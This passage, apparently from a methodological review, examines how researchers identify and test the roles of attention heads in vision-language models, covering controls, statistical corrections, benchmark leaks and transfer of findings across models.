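| Single objects in computer-made scenes | 78.2% | 76.4% | 36.9% |
| Object attributes in photographs | 74.8% | 74.3% | 51.0% |
| Counting | 88.4% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 66.5% | 69.4% | 43.0% |

General damage probably doesn't fully explain the failures. Park, Choi and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed, it usually still wrote a correctly formatted box, but in the wrong place. A badly damaged model would be more likely to break the format. However, coordinates require more precision than punctuation, so mild damage might affect them first.

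According to Kadir and Sonntag, this study also used only one set of random heads. For the box task, all 20 retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B are in layers 17–23, so a better comparison would draw random heads from those layers. Kadir and Sonntag tested 250 random sets matched by layer and found almost no effect. This makes it less likely that any 20 heads from the middle of the network would have the same effect as the retrieval heads.

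The two studies' results differ on where to measure attention. For the box task, heads chosen from the output tokens were usually the most important. When Park, Choi and colleagues chose 20 heads from the question tokens instead, disabling them left Qwen3-VL-8B at 51.1%. In Kadir and Sonntag's main necessity test, heads chosen from the question's words mattered most. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that writes coordinates can attend to the image again for each number, but Kadir and Sonntag read the letter probabilities before the model had written anything, so only attention from the prompt could contribute.

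The interventions differ too. Blocking a head from the image still lets it pass on information from the text, while zeroing its output removes information from both. This may partly explain why intervening on 20 retrieval heads lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the box task by 71 points, while Kadir and Sonntag's top 20 heads had necessity scores of only 0.015 and 0.036.

### Controls for a claim about a set of heads

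The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected set, the p-value (the chance of ranking this high if the selected set were just another random one) is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

If the selected set beats every random set, the p-value is 0.5 with one random set, 0.048 with 20 and 0.004 with 250. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, which gave them 12 chances of a lucky result, so they had to multiply the smallest p-value by 12. After that correction, 20 random sets could not have produced a significant result. With 250, the corrected p-value was 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

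Random heads should resemble the selected ones in more than their layer. Kadir and Sonntag's selected sets gave 17–24% of their attention to the image on average, and the random sets gave about 4–6%, so blocking the random heads from the image removed much less attention. Kadir and Sonntag also drew random sets whose image attention was closer to that of the selected sets, and the necessary sets still scored higher than all of these.

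However, they measured image attention from the last token, while the necessary heads act at the question's words. The new random sets may therefore still have had little image attention from those words. Matching the sets on that attention would test whether the model needs heads that find the right region, or whether any heads that attend strongly to the image from the question's words would be enough.

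To check for general damage, Kadir and Sonntag chose sets of heads that were likely to disrupt the model: attention sinks, heads that mostly attend to text, three whole layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. Blocking these sets from the image gave necessity scores of at most 0.025. They then blocked the same heads from the text on questions that the model could answer without the photograph. For every set except the sinks, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.23–0.78, so blocking those sets could cause damage.

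One of the necessary sets lowered it by 0.645 in the same test, so heads that carry image information can evidently matter for reading text as well. Studies that zero a head's whole output, as Park, Choi and colleagues did, need a comparable task without an image to show that the damage comes from losing image information.

The questions also need checking for leaks, which let a model find the answer without using the intended part of the picture. In one set of grids with mathematics questions, the model chose the right answer 85.0% of the time with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. In another benchmark, the right answer was "1" for about 80% of the questions. Steering or blocking image attention can't show much on such questions, because the model hardly needs the image.

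Kadir and Sonntag flagged three of the 14 converted tasks for problems like these. A random set of heads reached 81% of the steering score of the top 20 gaze heads on all 14 tasks, and 73% without the three flagged ones. For grids with four options, they recommend checking that accuracy is about 25% with a blank image and close to 100% when the prompt names the right photograph. One benchmark reached only 28% on the second check, because the marks that identified regions in its pictures were lost in the conversion to a grid.

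Testing only one size of head set can also be misleading. In Qwen3-VL-8B, disabling the top five retrieval heads reduced accuracy on the box task only from 91.3% to 84.1%, but disabling ten reduced it to 33.4%. Someone who stopped at five might have concluded that these heads hardly matter. In InternVL3.5-8B, whether gaze heads or random heads steered better depended on the size of the set.

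## From a test result to a general claim about a head

Suppose disabling a head makes a model give wrong answers about where the knife is in 100 photos. Concluding that the head "locates objects" would extend the result to other objects, other wordings of the question and perhaps other models, none of which the experiment tested. It would also assume that the answers went wrong because the model lost the knife's location, rather than something else the head supplies.

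### Heads named after mental functions

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) labelled heads with terms from human psychology, such as "high-level visual reception", "inference" and "decision-making". They took questions about pictures from nine existing datasets. GPT-4.1 split each question into steps and gave each step one of eight function labels, and human annotators checked the steps and corrected the labels. The result was 1,409 questions with 5,744 steps.

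One question shows a table from a medical study and asks for the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly an exposure is linked to a disease. The steps are to read the four numbers in the table (high-level visual reception), recall the formula (language knowledge recall), calculate 400 × 400 / (100 × 100) = 16 (math reasoning) and then pick the matching option (decision-making).

Jiang and colleagues had six models answer the steps and recorded each head's output at the most important tokens of the answer. For each head and function, they trained a simple classifier to tell steps with that function from the others. If the classifier was accurate, they labeled the head with that function.

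The label therefore describes the step the model was working on, which may not be what the head was doing. Answers to math steps probably contain more numbers than other answers, so a head that only carries digits could get the label "math reasoning". Jiang and colleagues checked that the steps' wording and length overlap between functions, but they recorded the outputs at the answers, and the answers could still differ between functions.

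Most heads can also contain information about the task. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), a study of models that control robots, even the 20 worst heads together distinguished a target task from other tasks with 81.25% accuracy.

To test the labels, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the top 10% of heads for each function by a number close to zero. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on math steps fell to 0%, compared with 66% when they disabled the same number of random heads. On inference steps it fell to 1%, compared with 85%. But across all six models and eight functions, the difference from random heads was not statistically significant in 11 of the 48 combinations, with p-values from 0.07 to 0.88.

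The result for math also depended heavily on the classifiers' input. Each classifier received a head's own output and the average output of all heads in the layer, so a head could score well because of the other heads. When Jiang and colleagues left out this average, disabling the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B had little effect. By an automatic measure, accuracy on math steps was 85% with the selected heads disabled and 93% with random heads disabled. When the average was included, these figures were 2% and 88%. This may be because including the average leads to many heads being selected from the same few layers, so disabling them removes much of a layer.

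Some of the errors fit the heads' labels. One model recommended the soup when asked which food in a picture is best for a cold. With its high-level visual heads disabled, it wrote that the only food in the picture was a sandwich. But in another example, disabling the heads for understanding language made a model write only "Your answer here". We can learn little from that about what the disabled heads specialise in, because the model didn't answer the question at all.

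The best evidence for the labels is that disabling the heads for one function usually harmed a different function less than disabling that function's own heads. However, when Jiang and colleagues disabled the heads for recalling facts in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on later steps it had previously answered correctly, it got only 17% of the math steps right. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which some functions support others. But the model also received its own earlier answers as input, so an early mistake could cause later ones, and they report no comparison with random heads for this experiment.

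They then tried two of the labels on samples from OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, and Clevr-Math, which asks for arithmetic with objects in simple scenes. The table shows accuracy before and after they disabled the heads:

| Model | OK-VQA, visual heads disabled | Clevr-Math, math heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% → 7% | 94% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% → 55% | 70% → 59% |
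| InternVL3-2B | 46% → 44% | 20% → 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% → 53% | 93% → 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21% → 18% | 14% → 14% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20% → 21% | 14% → 13% |

Jiang and colleagues describe a significant drop across all models, but only one of the six dropped sharply on OK-VQA. The questions they used to find the heads also included some from both datasets, so this wasn't a very demanding test of generality. The results better support the claim that Qwen2.5-VL-3B needs these heads for both kinds of question, and InternVL3-8B needs its math heads for arithmetic.

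### Testing a name by changing a word

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests the name given to a head more directly. The task uses only text, even for vision-language models. The prompt describes someone turning around in a room and lists what they see after each turn, and the model has to name what they see after the last one. For example, someone faces an avocado, turns right by 270 degrees and sees a router, then turns left by 90 degrees. They haven't faced that way before, so the correct answer is "unknown".

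In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, head 14 in layer 27 attended strongly to the word "unknown" in the instructions, even when the model named an object. Yang and colleagues tested whether this was because the head attends to whatever word the instructions give for cases with no clear answer. The strong attention disappeared when they replaced "unknown" with "sad" or "cannot", but returned when they used the Chinese translation of "unknown".

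So the head doesn't respond only to the word's role in the instructions or to its English spelling. This test could have shown that the name "unknown head" was wrong, so its result is better evidence for the name than another example of the head attending to the same word. Disabling the head also reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.8% to 40.7%, so the head affects what the model writes.

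Yang and colleagues also suggest that the head reflects a preference for cautious answers, which may come from alignment training. The word swap doesn't test this, because a head that always promotes words meaning "unknown", however clear the right answer is, would give the same results. A more informative test would compare the head's effect when the text determines the answer with its effect when it doesn't. Testing whether the preference comes from alignment training would require a version of the model from before that training. It is also unclear whether the head does the same thing when a question is about a picture.

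Later tests also narrowed what the name "gaze heads" covers, since most of the other heads that Gandikota and colleagues found by patching were not gaze heads. For example, none of the 16 heads involved in choosing the language of the answer was among the top 100 gaze heads.

### Choosing and testing heads on the same examples

If a thousand heads have no effect and each measurement has a typical random error of 1 percentage point, the largest apparent effect will be about 3 points. If a researcher picks that head and reports its effect on the same examples, the result will look real, but it should disappear on new examples.

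Jiang and colleagues trained their classifiers on separate questions, but they appear to have used the same test set to rank the heads and to measure the effect of disabling them. This reuse is less serious because they chose heads by the accuracy of the classifiers rather than by the damage caused by disabling them. Wang, Hu and Jiang did choose V-SEAM's heads by their effect on the answer, which probably inflated the gains they report.

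Choosing and scoring a head on the same images can also make very little difference. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared heads' attention with where people looked in 200 images. The study picked the best head on four fifths of the images and scored it on the rest, repeating this until every image had been used once for scoring. Using the same images for both steps would have raised the correlation by at most 0.003.

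Even then, it can be unclear which head is best. In one task, the two best heads in the model Molmo differed by less than 0.001, and the procedure picked the same head in only three of five rounds. A claim that one particular head is the most human-like might therefore not hold on new images, even though the correlation would.

### Other prompts and tasks

Testing a head on new examples of the same kind can't show whether it does the same thing when the prompt changes. Jiang and colleagues usually gave the model the original question and the earlier steps along with the current step. When they left out parts of this context, the ranking of heads changed noticeably.

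The same head can also work differently after a small change to the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined the same kind of name-completion task that Li and Janson used. When the order of the names changed, one head's signals stayed almost the same. Another head still passed on the name for the answer, but used a very different signal to do it. A researcher who disabled this second head would find that it mattered for both orders, and could miss the change in signal.

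Heads that matter for one task are more likely to matter for another if the tasks are similar. In LLaVA, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) found that datasets with related content shared more of their important heads, and that inverting heads chosen on a similar dataset reduced performance more than inverting heads chosen on a less similar one. For the robot models in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, the overlap in selected heads between tasks ranged from 5% to 74%.

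A claim about a small set of heads, such as "the five heads that find objects", is also riskier than one about a larger group. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads on comics and on photographs, using questions that named an object. The two rankings had the same head in first place and largely agreed on the top 100, but for sets of about three to eight heads, the overlap fell to as little as 33%.

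They also separated the heads shared by two rankings from the heads selected by only one. Across six comparisons, none of the 12 sets of unshared heads was significantly more necessary than random heads. This suggests that the heads a model needs mostly carry over between tasks. However, the unshared sets were generally smaller, with 9–65 heads compared with 35–91 in the shared sets, so they would probably have had weaker effects anyway.

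*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) chooses heads separately for each word a model writes, which avoids giving heads general labels. It estimates how much the word's score would fall if a head could not attend to the image, and keeps the heads with the largest estimates. For the word "sheep" in one caption, this selected 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads.

They then blocked the chosen heads from the image and measured the fall in the word's log-probability. WISH did better than five other ways of choosing heads, as expected, since it had chosen the heads by estimating almost the same effect on the same word. The poor results of some of the other methods are more informative. On average, choosing heads by their total attention to the image, or by how well their maps matched the object's outline, produced at most 37% of WISH's effect. So a map that matches the sheep's outline is weak grounds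 for calling a head "the sheep head", even for a single caption.

### The same head in another model

A result about "head 10 in layer 21" usually doesn't apply to the head with the same number in a separately trained model. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so if two heads in a layer swapped all their matrices, the model would give exactly the same answers. There is therefore no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in models trained from different random starts.

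Jaunet and colleagues had to allow for this when they compared three versions of their small model on the knife question. They searched all the heads in a layer for the best match between "knife" and an object, since comparing heads by number could have missed it. In the version that wrongly answered "yes", they found no good match, and one head linked "knife" mostly to fruit. In a version trained and run on correct object labels, a head linked the word to the knife. A third version started from that training and then learned to use a real detector. It linked "knife" to two boxes around the knife's handle and correctly answered "no".

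Separately trained models may not have matching heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained text-only transformers several times from different random starts and compared what their heads had learned. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, especially in deeper models. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer. If vision-language models behave the same way, this is a problem for much of the research on heads, because many of the heads it describes are in the middle layers.

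*RECAP* (2026) reports much better agreement. It ranked heads by how much each contributes when a model attends to the image again while reasoning, and the rankings from independently trained versions correlated at 0.74 or higher. If those versions started from the same language model, they would have inherited the same head numbering, so the result would be compatible with what Bali and colleagues found.

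Park, Yu and colleagues found that head 10 in layer 21 was the best pointer head in InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, at both sizes they tested of each. Both families build on Qwen3 language models, which could also explain why the best head was the same across families, but not, by itself, why it was the same across sizes.

Further training can also change which heads matter within one model. After Yang and colleagues trained all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's parameters on the rotation task, more heads strongly affected its answers, including some that had mattered little before. A list of a model's important heads may therefore be out of date once the model is trained further.

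### What experts could tell from the maps

Jaunet and colleagues tested how well people can draw conclusions from attention maps using their tool, VisQA. They asked six experts who build neural networks, none of them involved in the project, to examine six photo-question pairs. After a training session, the experts used the tool with the model's answers hidden. They had to predict whether the model would be right, what it would answer, and whether it would reason correctly or exploit a bias in its training data.

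They correctly predicted whether the answer would be correct about 75% of the time, and named the exact answer 61% of the time. Jaunet and colleagues report a precision of 75% for judging whether the model exploited bias, and compare it with 50% for guessing.

Nobody knew whether the model had exploited bias, however. Jaunet and colleagues inferred it from how rare the right answer was, as in their test for the language prior. If a model wrongly gives a very common answer when the right one is rare, it may have ignored the picture, or the detector may have missed the object. The test also misses biased answers that happen to be right. The 75% therefore measures agreement with a proxy for bias.

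An expert could also agree with this proxy without understanding the attention maps. If the photo shows something unusual and the question looks hard, the expert could reasonably guess that the model will give a common but wrong answer. A second group of experts, given the photos and questions but no maps, would have shown how much the maps helped. Jaunet and colleagues do not describe such a group.

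With six experts and six cases, there were at most 36 judgements for each question, and judgements about the same case are not independent. The cases may also have been easier than usual. Jaunet and colleagues used VisQA to decide whether the model was using bias in each case, then balanced the set partly on that basis, so they may have picked cases where the maps looked clear. They call the results encouraging and plan studies with more people.

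VisQA's charts show how each head behaves over about 1,500 photo-question pairs. In the interviews, four of the six experts considered these charts the least useful feature, mostly because they were hard to understand. Yet the experts also asked for a quick way to switch to similar cases, to see whether a behaviour occurred more than once.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

Outsiders can change the picture or question they give a closed commercial model and compare the answers, as Sun and colleagues did with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders can't see the attention maps, disable a head or copy its output, because the companies don't release the weights. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash got 76% of the rotation questions right without reasoning first, but they had to look for the "unknown" head in an open-weight model. All six models in *WISH* are also open-weight, although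 one author works at Google DeepMind.

Developers can examine the internals of their closed models. McGrath and colleagues, for example, worked at DeepMind when they studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, the company's text-only model. Outsiders without similar access have to extrapolate from open models to understand how a closed model's heads work.

Applying a result from one model to another is risky even within one family, since Qwen3-VL-2B needs its binding heads to answer and Qwen3-VL-32B can answer without them. A closed model may differ from both in size, design and training data.
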